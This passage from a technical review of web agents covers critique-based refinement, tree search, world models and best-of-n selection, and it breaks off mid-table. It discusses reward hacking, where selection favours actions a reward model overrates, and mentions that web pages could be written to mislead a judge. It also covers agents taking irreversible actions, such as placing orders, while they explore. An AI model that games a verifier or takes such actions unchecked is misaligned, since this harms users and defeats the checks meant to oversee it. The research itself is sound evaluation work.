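Kim and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work, which they say suggested that step-by-step feedback does not help and may do harm. *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024), the work they cite, reports milder results than that. In its refinement test, GPT-4o-mini proposed an action, a world model predicted the outcome, and GPT-4o-mini could then revise the action.

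Chae and colleagues ran this test only on WebArena's map tasks. The plain agent succeeded on 11.6% of them, and the agent with refinement on 13.4%. An agent that instead scored the predicted results of several candidate actions and took the best succeeded on 22.3%. These percentages are consistent with 13, 15 and 25 successes in 112 tasks. Refinement therefore gained two tasks, far too few to show whether it helps or hurts.

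The comparison was also uneven. The plain agent executed the most frequent of 20 sampled actions, while refinement started from a single action, so refinement had to make up for starting without a vote among samples to show any gain. The selecting agent also drew 20 samples and considered the three most frequent actions, so its large lead over refinement is partly due to the extra samples.

The two papers' results differ little on the one site where both tested refinement. On WebArena-Lite's 31 map tasks, refinement with Web-Shepherd solved one more task with the 3B model and one fewer with the 8B. Kim and colleagues' more positive result comes from sites where Chae and colleagues did not test refinement.

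Kim and colleagues suggest that their feedback works better because Web-Shepherd has learned to recognise patterns of poor behaviour as well as the effects of actions. This is plausible, and Web-Shepherd may have been especially well prepared for this test because its training data includes rejected actions sampled from GPT-4o-mini, the same model that served as the policy. If the explanation is right, the critiques may be less useful to a policy that makes different mistakes.

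Other differences between the procedures could matter as much. Web-Shepherd's agent rewrites an action only after the score falls, and it can return to the original. Chae and colleagues describe no such safeguards, so their agent could lose a good action to a needless rewrite. The source of their feedback is also unclear. In the main text, the policy reads the predicted page, but in the appendix it reads feedback from the model that scores predictions. Wrong predictions could mislead the policy in either case. Of 50 wrong predictions that Chae and colleagues examined, 42% described things that would not appear on the page, such as products the shop does not sell.

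### Rewriting without new information

Language models were revising their own work before web reward models existed. In Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023), a language model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, with no further training. In Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023), an agent that has failed a task writes down what went wrong and reads the note before trying again. This requires a second attempt at the task, which is unsafe if the first has already bought something. Web-Shepherd's procedure is closer to Self-Refine but takes the critique from a separate, trained model.

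That difference matters because researchers have long doubted whether models can correct their own mistakes without outside help. If a policy could reliably detect its mistake by rereading the page, it would often have avoided making it.

Lee and colleagues tested one such method, recursive self-aggregation, on WebArena-Lite. It starts with a set of candidate actions, which the policy's own model combines and improves over several rounds without a trained judge. The reported call counts are consistent with rewriting every candidate in every round, so 16 candidates and four rounds take 16 × 5 = 80 calls per step.

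| Method | Candidates | Rounds | Calls per step | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 10 | none | 10 | 43.2% |
| One arbiter | 10 | none | 11 | 44.0% |
| Self-aggregation | 8 | 2 | 24 | 41.0% |
| Self-aggregation | 8 | 4 | 40 | 41.0% |
| Self-aggregation | 16 | 2 | 48 | 42.0% |
| Self-aggregation | 16 | 4 | 80 | 43.6% |

The differences are too small to rank the methods, but the extra calls clearly helped little. Lee and colleagues also applied self-aggregation to an agent that writes a plan before acting. With 40 calls per step, the agent completed only 35.2% of the tasks, whether an arbiter or a random draw chose the final plan.

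Lee and colleagues suspect that self-aggregation suits problems where more reasoning improves the solution, such as mathematics. The right action on a web page depends on facts about the site, and rereading the candidates does not reveal where a link leads. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it. One possible test would be to add a predicted next page to the same procedure.

Rewriting can even do worse than starting again. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested small code-writing models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. After a failure, a model either started again or saw its failed program with real feedback from running it or with a placebo. The real feedback was no better than the placebo at any size, and the differences of 0 to 2.6 points could all be due to chance. Compared with starting again, seeing the failed program lowered the pass rate by 6.1 points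 for the 1.5B model and 6.9 for the 3B model. At 7B, asking the model to reflect on its failure gained a statistically insignificant 0.8 points and used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

The study tested small models writing programs, and a test result may explain an error less clearly than a critique does. But the study still shows why the missing control matters, because Web-Shepherd's agent is also shown its rejected action, and the same anchoring could be limiting its rewrites. In that case, two fresh samples would do better than two rewrites.

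More rounds are unlikely to help much. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, about half of the gain over eight rounds came in the first two. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) let models criticise and revise their own answers for up to five rounds and found that the gains levelled off. Using reinforcement learning to improve the self-critiques was not enough to change this on mathematics problems, but adding an objective that trained the model on feedback text brought a significant improvement. Kim and colleagues' limit of two rewrites therefore seems reasonable.

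### How well policies use a correct critique

Even a correct critique is useful only if the policy acts on it. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2025) tested whether models do this under nearly ideal conditions. A model attempted a problem, and if its answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake. GPT-4.1 mini could see the correct answer, and the full solution where one existed, but a filter kept it from giving the answer away. The first model then had up to ten chances to correct itself.

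Every model tested was less accurate than it would have been if it had used all the feedback. Even the best models fell short of that accuracy by 15 to 25 points on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and by 3 to 8 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Jiang and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors occurred because the model failed to use clear and accurate feedback, and fewer because the feedback was faulty.

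On multiple-choice questions, the models often kept returning to one or two options that had already been rejected. A model that eliminated each rejected option would answer any four-option question correctly by its fourth try. Raising the temperature and explicitly ruling out earlier answers helped, but the models still fell short of that ceiling. A web agent could easily rule out earlier actions in the same way, by refusing any rewrite that repeats a rejected one.

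Detailed feedback was still much better than a bare statement that the answer was wrong. For Llama 4 Maverick, it raised final accuracy by 26.7 points on AIME (8 of the 30 problems) and by 10.6 points on GPQA. This supports giving the policy Web-Shepherd's full critique. However, Jiang and colleagues gave feedback only on wrong answers, so it could never lead a model to abandon a correct one. Web-Shepherd judges actions without access to the correct answers, so it will criticise some actions that are correct.

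*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) includes the comparison that Kim and colleagues left out, though for written answers instead of web actions. Models revised flawed answers with or without outside feedback. On 2,000 answers with deliberately introduced flaws, a large model fixed the problem 95.6% of the time with feedback and 86.3% without it, while a small model fixed it 77.9% and 42.7% of the time. On a set of 1,000 more natural examples, the large model fixed 89% with feedback and 70% without it, and the small model 53% and 26%. The small model gained more from feedback, which suggests that critiques may help a weak policy such as GPT-4o-mini more than a current one. The large model's results without feedback also show how much improvement can come from revision alone.

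The form of the feedback may also matter. *AdaPRA* (2026), a method for data-science agents, gives the agent the reward model's criticism as a list of issues, each with a suggested action. For every issue, the agent must either take the suggested action or explain in one line why it does not yet apply. This makes criticism harder to ignore and lets the agent reject bad advice. In the kettle example, the policy could have replied that the shop has no stock filter and scrolled down as planned.

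Developers could also train the critic to write critiques that lead to better rewrites. Web-Shepherd learned to write critiques by imitating examples, and its critiques have mainly been shown to help with scoring. When Kim and colleagues trained a 3B version to give verdicts without critiques, its accuracy fell substantially. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) instead rewards the critic according to how good the resulting rewrites are, using four critiques per answer and five rewrites per critique. Doing the same for web actions would require a dependable way to tell whether a rewritten action is better, and the reward model may not be good enough for that.

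### Rewriting search queries during training

*SmartSearch* (Wen, Dong and Dou, 2026) uses critiques to train a better policy, so the finished agent does not need critiques. The agent answers questions by querying a search tool. In one example, it needs the birth date of the actor Kevin McCarthy but leaves out "actor" from its query, gets results about the politician of the same name, and fails to answer the question.

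During training, the agent completes a whole attempt before a process reward model marks each query as good or bad. A query is good if it doesn't return too many documents the agent has already seen, and if a language model judges that it was necessary and that the results contained what the agent was looking for. A 3B model rewrites each bad query using a written explanation of the problem, and the agent continues from there.

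This method cannot check an action before the agent executes it, because the reward model takes the search results and the correct answer to the user's question as input. It is practical in training, where the answers are known and an extra search does no harm. The original and rewritten attempts then serve as examples of worse and better searches.

Wen and colleagues ran the control that is missing from the Web-Shepherd experiment, although for training. In the second of three training stages, they compared rewritten attempts with attempts generated from scratch. Rewriting raised the average share of exactly correct answers on four question sets from 31.4% to 33.5%. In the third stage, which uses reinforcement learning, they tested rewriting and query rewards separately:

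| Third training stage | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 34.8% |
| With rewriting only | 35.1% |
| With rewards for good queries only | 35.8% |
| With both | 37.5% |

Rewriting added 1.7 points when combined with the query rewards, but almost nothing by itself. A likely reason is that without those rewards, the agent is rewarded for a better query only if it changes the final answer. The evidence for the 1.7-point gain is weak, however, because nearly half of it comes from Bamboogle, where the agent answered four more of the 125 questions correctly.

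Replacing the 3B model with a larger one for both scoring and rewriting improved the results by less than a point on a related measure and took nearly five times as long. For web agents, the same approach would suit searches and other harmless actions on sites that researchers can reset. A developer could train the policy on the rewrites that led to success, and would then not need a critique at every step.

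## Looking several steps ahead and undoing mistakes

With best-of-n selection and refinement, the agent commits to an action before it sees the next page. In the terms of *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), it searches to a depth of one. Such an agent can easily reject a useful action. For example, if a shop shows stock only on product pages, the agent has to open the cheapest kettle's page to find out whether it is available, but nothing on the list of kettles shows that the click will help.

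A harmful action can also look fine until much later. Dihan and colleagues describe a forum where filling in the web address field of a new post causes a server error, which appears only after the agent has written the title and text and submitted the post. The agent could not tell which step had caused the error, so it repeated the sequence until it failed the task.

Chae and colleagues measured how much it helps to see an action's result. At steps from WebArena tasks, they gave GPT-4o ten candidate actions, one of them right. GPT-4o picked the right one 53% of the time from the current page alone, and 73% when it also had the page each action led to. An agent can get this information by trying the actions or by predicting their results.

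### Tree search in the real browser

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, had the agent try actions on the website itself and return to an earlier page when the results were poor. The search keeps a list of pages it has reached but not yet scored, known as the frontier. Starting from the current page, it repeats these steps:

1. Take the page with the highest priority from the frontier, and have a value model score it from 0 to 1.
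2. If the score is the highest so far, record this page as the best.
3. If the score reaches a set threshold, or the search has scored 20 pages, stop and go to the best page.
4. Otherwise, if the page is fewer than five actions deep, execute the policy's five most frequent proposals from that page and add the resulting pages to the frontier. Each new page takes its parent's score as its priority.

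A full tree with five branches per page and five levels has 3,905 pages below the starting page, so the search can score only a tiny part of it. The value model is GPT-4o, prompted with the instruction, the screenshots and the previous actions. It rates the task as complete (1), on track (0.5) or failing (0), and the score is the average of 20 ratings.

Returning to an earlier page is difficult because the browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed. Koh and colleagues therefore reset the whole environment and replay the actions that led to that page.

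In 2024, tree search raised GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena from 15.0% to 19.2%. On VisualWebArena, a benchmark of 910 tasks that involve images, the rate rose from 18.9% to 26.4%. Current agents score far higher even without tree search, but the tests of search depth, which used 200 VisualWebArena tasks, are still informative.

| Depth | Actions tried per page | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | | 24.5% |
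| 1 | 3 | 26.0% |
| 1 | 5 | 32.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 31.5% |
| 2 | 5 | 35.0% |
| 3 | 5 | 35.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 37.0% |

Trying five actions and looking one page ahead produced 7.5 of the 12.5 points gained. Increasing the depth from two to five solved only four more tasks, which could be due to chance. Most of the benefit seems to come from seeing each action's immediate result.

When Koh and colleagues replaced the value model with the benchmark's own checker, the success rate rose to 43.5%. Most of the remaining failures happened because the search never reached a page where the task was complete. But the checker gives no credit for partial progress, so it is a poor guide to which page to explore next.

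### Why live sites are different

This kind of search executes every candidate action before scoring the result, so a harmful action does its damage even if the value model then scores the page zero. In a benchmark, resetting the environment erases the damage.

An agent cannot reset a live shop to an earlier state. Suppose it tries "Place order", one of its five candidate actions, and the confirmation page shows a red kettle instead of a blue one. Returning to the basket does not cancel the order, and replaying the earlier actions could place a second one. A sent message is even harder to undo, because even if the agent can delete it, the recipient may already have read it.

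The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns of the same problem with checkpoints. An agent that restores a saved state and retries may send a payment twice unless the system has recorded that the first payment went through. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back.

*Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes reversible actions, such as ticking a box in an unsubmitted form, from irreversible ones, such as completing a financial settlement. Between these are actions that a later action can compensate for. For instance, cancelling an order may bring a refund, but the shopper could still lose a discount that has since expired. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) therefore argues that an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone. The agent also needs the earlier state, permission to restore it, a tested way of doing so, and protection for any work done since.

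Koh and colleagues suggest using a classifier to keep destructive actions out of the search. The agent could then explore freely while reading and searching, but stop before it pays or sends anything.

Without a reset, an agent has to repair its mistakes with ordinary actions, such as removing the wrong kettle from the basket. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) studied this ability in agents that operate desktop computers and found it critical to reliable performance. But tests of recovery tend to leave out the most serious mistakes. *PrecogUI* (2026), which describes an agent for graphical interfaces, excludes purchases and sent messages from its autonomous tests because its error detector checks only for unexpected screens and page changes and does not decide whether an irreversible action should be allowed.

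### Predicting the next page

With a world model, the agent can compare the predicted results of its actions without executing any. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built an agent called WebDreamer that does this. The policy proposes several actions and removes those that look irrelevant. For each remaining action, a language model briefly describes how the page would change. GPT-4o then rates the predicted outcome on Koh and colleagues' scale of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the agent executes the action with the highest average rating.

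Gu and colleagues tested WebDreamer on 233 VisualWebArena tasks and two sets of tasks on live websites, where they could not run tree search.

| Method | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lookahead | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| Tree search | 26.2% | not possible | not possible |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o predictions | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
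| WebDreamer, Qwen2-VL-7B predictions | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| WebDreamer, Dreamer-7B predictions | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |

With GPT-4o, the agent completed about 118 of the 437 tasks with lookahead and 88 without it. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although each of the individual gains could be. Dreamer-7B is Qwen2-VL-7B after further training on 3.1 million recorded page changes. It did better than the original model on all three benchmarks, which suggests that the quality of the predictions matters.

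Rating actions without predicting their outcomes brought only a small gain on VisualWebArena's shopping tasks. In practice, WebDreamer looks only one page ahead, because on Online-Mind2Web it did best with one predicted step and worse with two or three. On an imagined page, the model tended to propose convenient actions that the real page would not offer, so every route began to look promising.

Chae and colleagues trained a smaller world model, based on Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the pages before and after each recorded action, listed the elements added, removed or changed, and had a language model turn the list into a short description. The world model learned to predict these descriptions, and a second 8B model scored them. Choosing actions by these scores raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate on WebArena's 812 tasks from 9.4% to 13.5% and GPT-4o's from 12.8% to 16.6%, a gain of just over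 30 tasks each.

They also tested variants on 200 of the tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the policy:

| What the scoring model receives | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The action only | 36 |
| A description predicted by an untrained GPT-4o-mini | 35 |
| A prediction of the full page | 29 |
| A description predicted by the trained model | 44 |

Predicting the full page did worst, probably because so little of the page depends on the action. The agent completed eight more tasks with the trained model than with no predictions, but that difference could be chance. The model learned from about 14,000 steps on WebArena's own sites, so it may do worse on unfamiliar ones. In a sample of its wrong predictions, 26% were mistakes about how page elements work. For example, it predicted that a search would succeed when the agent had not cleared the old search text.

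Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, addressed the shortage of varied data by training on more than a million trajectories, mostly from the open web. They report that WebWorld works better than GPT-5 as the world model for choosing actions. However, they filter out every recorded step where the page did not change, to remove loading failures. Clicks that do nothing are a common mistake, and a model that has rarely seen one may wrongly predict that the page will change.

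*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* gets training data from another source by merging recorded attempts that pass through the same page, which shows what different actions led to from there. Using the paper's world model to choose actions also improved success on WebArena-Lite.

Predicting outcomes lets an agent reject bad actions without trying them, but a wrong prediction can still lead it to take one. For example, if the world model predicts that "Buy now" will open a review page, but the shop charges the saved card immediately, the error becomes apparent only after the agent has paid.

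### WebOperator

Dihan and colleagues' WebOperator scores actions before executing them, as Web-Shepherd does, but it also keeps a frontier of unexecuted actions from several pages. If the current route looks poor, the agent can go back and try one of these. GPT-4o writes a checklist and scores each action against it.

WebOperator orders actions by type as well as score. It normally executes safe actions first and holds back destructive actions and final answers. Destructive actions change stored data, for example by submitting a form or deleting a file. WebOperator can move one up the order when the frontier is full or holds more than one destructive action.

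WebOperator checks for destructive actions twice. Before execution, it flags most button clicks and any typed text that ends with the Enter key. It exempts links and buttons with labels such as "back" or "search". After execution, it checks the browser's network traffic for POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests, which usually change data, whereas GET requests usually just fetch it. Only about 37% of the flagged actions turned out to be destructive.

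Missing an unsafe action could do more harm than a false alarm, which only delays a useful action. The published algorithm treats every action as safe when the user is not logged in, so it would not flag a purchase through guest checkout. The network check would detect the purchase only after the order had gone through.

Once WebOperator confirms a destructive action, it discards all earlier pages and starts a new search tree from the current one. This keeps the agent from returning to a basket that no longer matches the shop's records. These rules protect the search but do not require the user's approval before the agent buys something.

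To go back, WebOperator opens a parallel tab and loads the nearest earlier page that has its own address and stays the same after a refresh. It then replays only the remaining steps, such as scrolling or filling in a field, while checking that the element it needs still exists, has the same label and state, and has similar surroundings. If any check fails, it closes the tab and leaves the original page as it was. The parallel tab does not protect the site's stored data, so going back this way is safe only if the replayed steps are harmless.

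The ablation on 155 WebArena-Lite tasks shows what the search added to an agent that already validated its proposals and chose among several.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Actions generated per task |
|---|---|---|
| Several candidates, no tree search | 85 | 25.3 |
| With basic tree search | 80 | 24.8 |
| With destructive-action handling and saved pages | 80 | 27.1 |
| With the rules for ordering actions | 91 | 29.7 |
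| With backtracking tested in a parallel tab | 93 | 31.3 |

Basic tree search completed five fewer tasks than the agent without search, and the full system completed eight more. Either difference could be due to chance. The rules for ordering actions brought the largest gain, so deciding when to backtrack or stop may matter more than being able to backtrack.

Dihan and colleagues report that about 40% of successful tasks required at least one backtrack, but probably not all of those tasks needed it. If they had, removing backtracking would have cut the success rate from 60% to about 36%. The agent without tree search still reached 55%.

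On the full WebArena, WebOperator completed 54.6% of tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 19.2% for Koh and colleagues' search. Better search cannot explain most of that gap, because WebOperator's plain agent completed 48% of the WebArena-Lite tasks. WebOperator also retrieves examples from past attempts on WebArena's own sites, and a new website would have no such examples. Its success rate rose from 24.4% with a budget of five steps to 54.6% with 20, partly because some tasks take more than five steps.

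On live websites, WebOperator completed 82 of 129 tasks, while AgentOccam, an agent without tree search, completed 63. Nearly two thirds of those tasks were on Wolfram Alpha, Hugging Face, Google Search and arXiv, where an agent has few chances to buy or delete anything.

More recent systems differ in how they decide where to return. *BEAP-Agent* (2026) goes back to the nearest earlier screen with an untried option. In *TreeFlex* (2026), the model learns which saved checkpoint to continue from, and each checkpoint marks the end of a stretch of work instead of a single action.

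### Choosing among whole attempts

If the environment allows unlimited retries, an agent can finish several attempts and keep the best. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B reward model for this purpose. They ran a tree search in three simulated environments, including WebShop, and estimated each state's value from the outcomes of attempts that continued from it. They then trained the model to predict those values.

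Two methods use the reward model. Best-of-five runs five complete attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. Beam search keeps five unfinished attempts at a time, tries five actions from each, and retains the five highest-scoring of the 25 results.

| Method | Average over nine tasks | WebShop | WebShop, fine-tuned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 52.7 | 57.8 | 61.4 |
| Best-of-five, prompted judge | 52.1 | 55.6 | 60.5 |
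| Best-of-five, trained reward model | 61.5 | 62.4 | 71.0 |
| Beam search, trained reward model | 63.3 | 64.4 | 75.3 |

These scores mostly measure partial progress, so they are not comparable with WebArena's success rates. Beam search scored another 1.8 points higher on average than best-of-five, but it tried about five times as many actions per step. As with Web-Shepherd, the trained reward model did better than a prompted judge the same size as the policy.

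Neither method suits a real shop. Best-of-five could place five orders before choosing one, as in Kim and colleagues' example of the plane tickets. Beam search also needs separate copies of the environment, because otherwise all the attempts would share one basket. In Koh and colleagues' tests on VisualWebArena, choosing among whole attempts levelled off at a success rate of about 30%, while tree search reached 32% with a similar amount of computation and 37% with more.

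### What lookahead costs

Gu and colleagues timed three GPT-4o agents on VisualWebArena. The table gives the average seconds per task, with the number of browser actions in brackets.

| Site | No lookahead | WebDreamer | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified ads | 68 (3.4) | 184 (4.1) | 749 (9.9) |
| Forum | 84 (5.1) | 234 (5.2) | 972 (13.6) |
| Shopping | 88 (4.5) | 179 (4.5) | 786 (11.4) |

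WebDreamer took two to three times as long as the plain agent, and tree search took nine to twelve times as long. Chae and colleagues report a similar gap, with 140 seconds per task for their agent and 748 for tree search. At 748 seconds each, WebArena's 812 tasks would take about a week to run one after another. Tree search also cost 6.8 times as much in model fees as Chae and colleagues' agent, partly because it used screenshots while their agent read text.

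Kim and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a GPT-4o tree search on all 812 tasks would cost about $14,000. At Koh and colleagues' success rate of 19.2%, that comes to roughly $90 per completed task. Current models and prices would give a different figure, but every page the search explores and abandons would still add to the cost.

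## How errors in the reward model limit selection

Sampling more candidates raises coverage, but it also creates more chances for reward model errors. Best-of-n selection picks the action with the highest score, and an action can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Past some number of candidates, overrated actions are selected so often that further sampling lowers the success rate, an effect called over-optimisation.

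### A model in which more candidates hurt

Suppose each action sampled from the policy on some page has a 0.4 probability of being right, 0.5 of being plainly wrong, and 0.1 of being a decoy. A decoy is a wrong action that the reward model scores above every right one. The reward model makes no other mistakes.

The agent then takes a right action only if the n samples include at least one right action and no decoy. The chance of drawing no decoy is 0.9^n, but that includes a 0.5^n chance that every sample is plainly wrong, so

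step success = 0.9^n − 0.5^n

| Samples | Coverage | Selection accuracy | Step success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% | 60% |
| 5 | 92% | 61% | 56% |
| 10 | 99% | 35% | 35% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 12% | 12% |

The agent does best when it samples three actions, and it does worse with ten than with one. With twenty, the samples almost always include a right action, but the agent usually takes a wrong one that the reward model scores higher.

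One wrong sample in six is a decoy, so the reward model in this example ranks a right action above a random wrong one 83% of the time. That is not unusually bad, since a prompted GPT-4o did about as well on WebPRMBench. If only 1% of samples were decoys and 59% were plainly wrong, step success would peak at 91% with eight samples and still be 82% with twenty.

Step success would decline more gently on a benchmark, because many pages have no decoy. If one page in five behaves as above and the rest have no decoys, step success peaks at 87% with eight samples and falls to 84% with sixteen. Fan and colleagues found that Bel's gain stopped growing after eight samples. This mix of pages could explain that result, but so could coverage levelling off.

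### Dropping rare candidates first

Suppose the decoy is a single action, and the agent draws 20 samples from the policy but considers only actions that appear at least four times. The right action passes this filter 98% of the time and the decoy 13% of the time. Step success rises from 12% to about 86%. More samples now help, because each action's share of the samples settles near its true probability.

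The reward model is still needed because the plainly wrong samples may all be the same action. In that case, the policy proposes that action half the time, and a vote will usually select it. After filtering, only that action and the right one remain, and the reward model picks correctly between them.

The filter doesn't remove a decoy that is a common mistake, and it can remove the right action when that action is rare. An action with a 5% chance per sample has less than a 2% chance of appearing four or more times in 20 samples. Kim and colleagues use a milder filter that keeps the five most frequent distinct actions. If the policy proposes five or fewer, this filter removes nothing, and a decoy sampled once is treated the same as an action sampled a dozen times.

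### How far selection moves the policy

Theorists measure the strength of selection by the KL divergence between the chosen outputs and the policy's ordinary outputs. For n independent samples, this is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the bound is 0.43 for three samples, 0.81 for five, 2.05 for twenty and about 10 for 60,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound, and a loose one when a few outputs are likely. In the paper's simplest example, the policy has two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most turn a 50% choice into a certainty, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69, but the formula's value keeps growing with n.

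Web agents often resemble this example because many pages offer only a few plausible actions. If each of the three kinds of sample in the decoy model is one action, the exact divergence is 0.35 with three samples and 1.76 with twenty. The divergence is at most log 10, or 2.3, even when the agent always takes the decoy, so a small divergence does not guarantee safety.

### The over-optimisation curve

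In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as selection gets stronger. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences between pairs of answers to written instructions. Then they selected answers with a smaller reward model and scored them with the 6-billion-parameter model.

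If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward closely followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the small reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at d = α/β, which is four times the divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more selection. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

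Random noise alone does not explain why the curve falls. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected share of the apparent improvement that is real is then

Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

When true quality and the reward model's error have equal variances, half of the improvement in score is real, and this real gain keeps growing with n. True quality falls only if the reward model's errors become more common among the highest scores. Gao and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to outputs unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, and selection may then favour answers that are far too long.

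Decoys are errors of this kind, so averaging Web-Shepherd's five judgments would not remove them.

Selection in web agents is much weaker than in most of this experiment. With five samples, d is at most 0.9, compared with about 3.2 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues used one kind of task and an artificial standard of quality, so their α and β do not carry over to web actions. They also did not test deliberate manipulation, and someone could write a web page to mislead a judge.

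### Best-of-n with imperfect verifiers

Later theory confirms that n can be too large. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n can be optimal if n is ideal and the policy gives good answers enough probability. With a large n, it selects answers that score well without being good, a problem known as reward hacking. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) analyses a modified form of best-of-n intended to prevent this.

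Another remedy is to stop looking for the highest score. In Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, a model writes programs until one passes a set of unit tests, and that program is the answer. Applied to the decoy model, the agent would execute the first action that scores above some threshold. If the threshold separates plainly wrong actions from the rest, four out of five accepted actions are right, and

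step success = 0.8 × (1 − 0.5^n)

This gives 78% with up to five tries and 80% with up to twenty, compared with 56% and 12% for taking the highest score. It needs only about two samples on average. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes earlier work in which a rule that accepts or rejects samples similarly reduced the problem of best-of-n failing to improve with n. However, finding a threshold that works on every page may be difficult.

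An agent that accepts the first candidate with a good score can still accept a wrong one that the reward model overrates. Stroebl and colleagues show that false positives, which are wrong programs that pass the tests, limit accuracy. If only 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, it can never match a strong model that is right 85% of the time on its first try, however many programs the weak model writes.

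They also applied a penalty for each false positive. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even when computation was free, and with a large enough penalty it was zero for a weak model. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that finally passes on a hard problem is more likely to be a false positive. In the decoy model, acting is worthwhile only if the loss from a wrong action is less than four times the gain from a right one, which may not be true of an irreversible payment.

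A developer can measure these errors before deciding how many candidates to use. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) estimates coverage and the verifier's errors from a pilot run, then jointly chooses the policies, the numbers of samples and verifier calls, and the acceptance thresholds. It accounts for the possibility that repeated calls to the same verifier will make the same mistake. Its tests on agents used software engineering tasks, but the approach would also suit web agents.

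### What changes over a sequence of steps

Most of this theory covers a single choice among finished answers. A web agent chooses at every step, so the effects of selection add up. With five candidates at each of ten steps, the bound on the total divergence is 8.1, the same as for a single choice among nearly 9,000 finished attempts. The actual divergence is probably much smaller, since many pages have one obvious action, but choosing among five candidates at every step is still stronger selection than it appears.

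An error at one step can also make later errors more likely. The samples at any one page are independent, but the page depends on the agent's previous choices. Web-Shepherd's training data contains only pages from correct human attempts. After a bad choice, the agent may reach a page unlike any of them, where the reward model is less reliable. A fixed decoy probability would then understate the risk.

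The value of an action also depends on what the agent does next. Scrolling to a hidden button is useful only if the agent then clicks it, so an action has no true score independent of the agent's policy.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) examines how small scoring errors accumulate when a verifier guides generation step by step. In one example, a model writes a string of H letters from *a*, *b* and *c*, and any string without a *c* is valid. The verifier overrates strings ending in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε, so the model picks *a* slightly too often. As H grows, the distribution of its strings diverges from the correct one at least as fast as ε√H, until the two barely overlap.

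This example is less worrying for web agents than it sounds, because every string the model writes is still valid. An agent that slightly prefers one of two working routes will still finish the task.

Their other example is closer to a real problem on the web. The verifier's score is one step late, so it reflects the previous choice. Every current option gets the same score, so the score has no effect on the choice. A web reward model has a similar problem when it cannot predict what a click will do, because the candidates' scores then mostly reflect progress already made.

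A score that arrives after a step has been taken can still show that the step was bad. Rohatgi and colleagues use this in an algorithm that sometimes erases the last step and tries again. They prove that, for a broad class of verifier errors, the algorithm's accuracy does not fall as the sequence gets longer. They tested it on text, where any step can be erased. A web agent can use the same idea only for steps it can undo.

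### The errors that researchers observed

Kim and colleagues list the three most frequent sources of error in Web-Shepherd's live runs but don't say how common each was. First, Web-Shepherd misjudges the later effects of an action. In their example, the agent needed to scroll down to find a save button, but Web-Shepherd gave a higher score to clicking something else. Second, it misreads the page or overlooks earlier actions, which led an agent to repeat a step it had already completed. Third, it invents checklist items, such as a visit to a customer reviews section that the site does not have.

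Zhang and colleagues describe two recurring failures of WebArbiter on GitLab. In one task, the user wanted to see a to-do list. Both candidate actions targeted the right link, but one clicked it and the other only hovered over it. WebArbiter gave 40% of the weight to correctness and safety, and chose the hover on the grounds that it would gather information without leaving the page, but hovering did nothing.

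In the other task, the agent had to set the user's status. One candidate's thought correctly described the "Set status" option, but its click used identifier 6780 instead of 6678. WebArbiter gave correct element references a weight of 25% in its criteria, but it accepted the wrong number and chose this action over opening "Edit profile" because the stated intention matched the task so well.

Zhang and colleagues attribute both failures to the limits of judging from text, and suggest adding screenshots or explicit checks of the element. A program could check the element with little computation by looking up the identifier in the accessibility tree and giving the judge its label. The hover is harder to catch in advance because the tree does not show what hovering would do.

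### Which errors more samples would worsen

Neither paper varied the number of candidates in live runs, so the table is based on reasoning from the decoy model.

| Error | Likely effect of more samples | Would dropping rare proposals help? |
|---|---|---|
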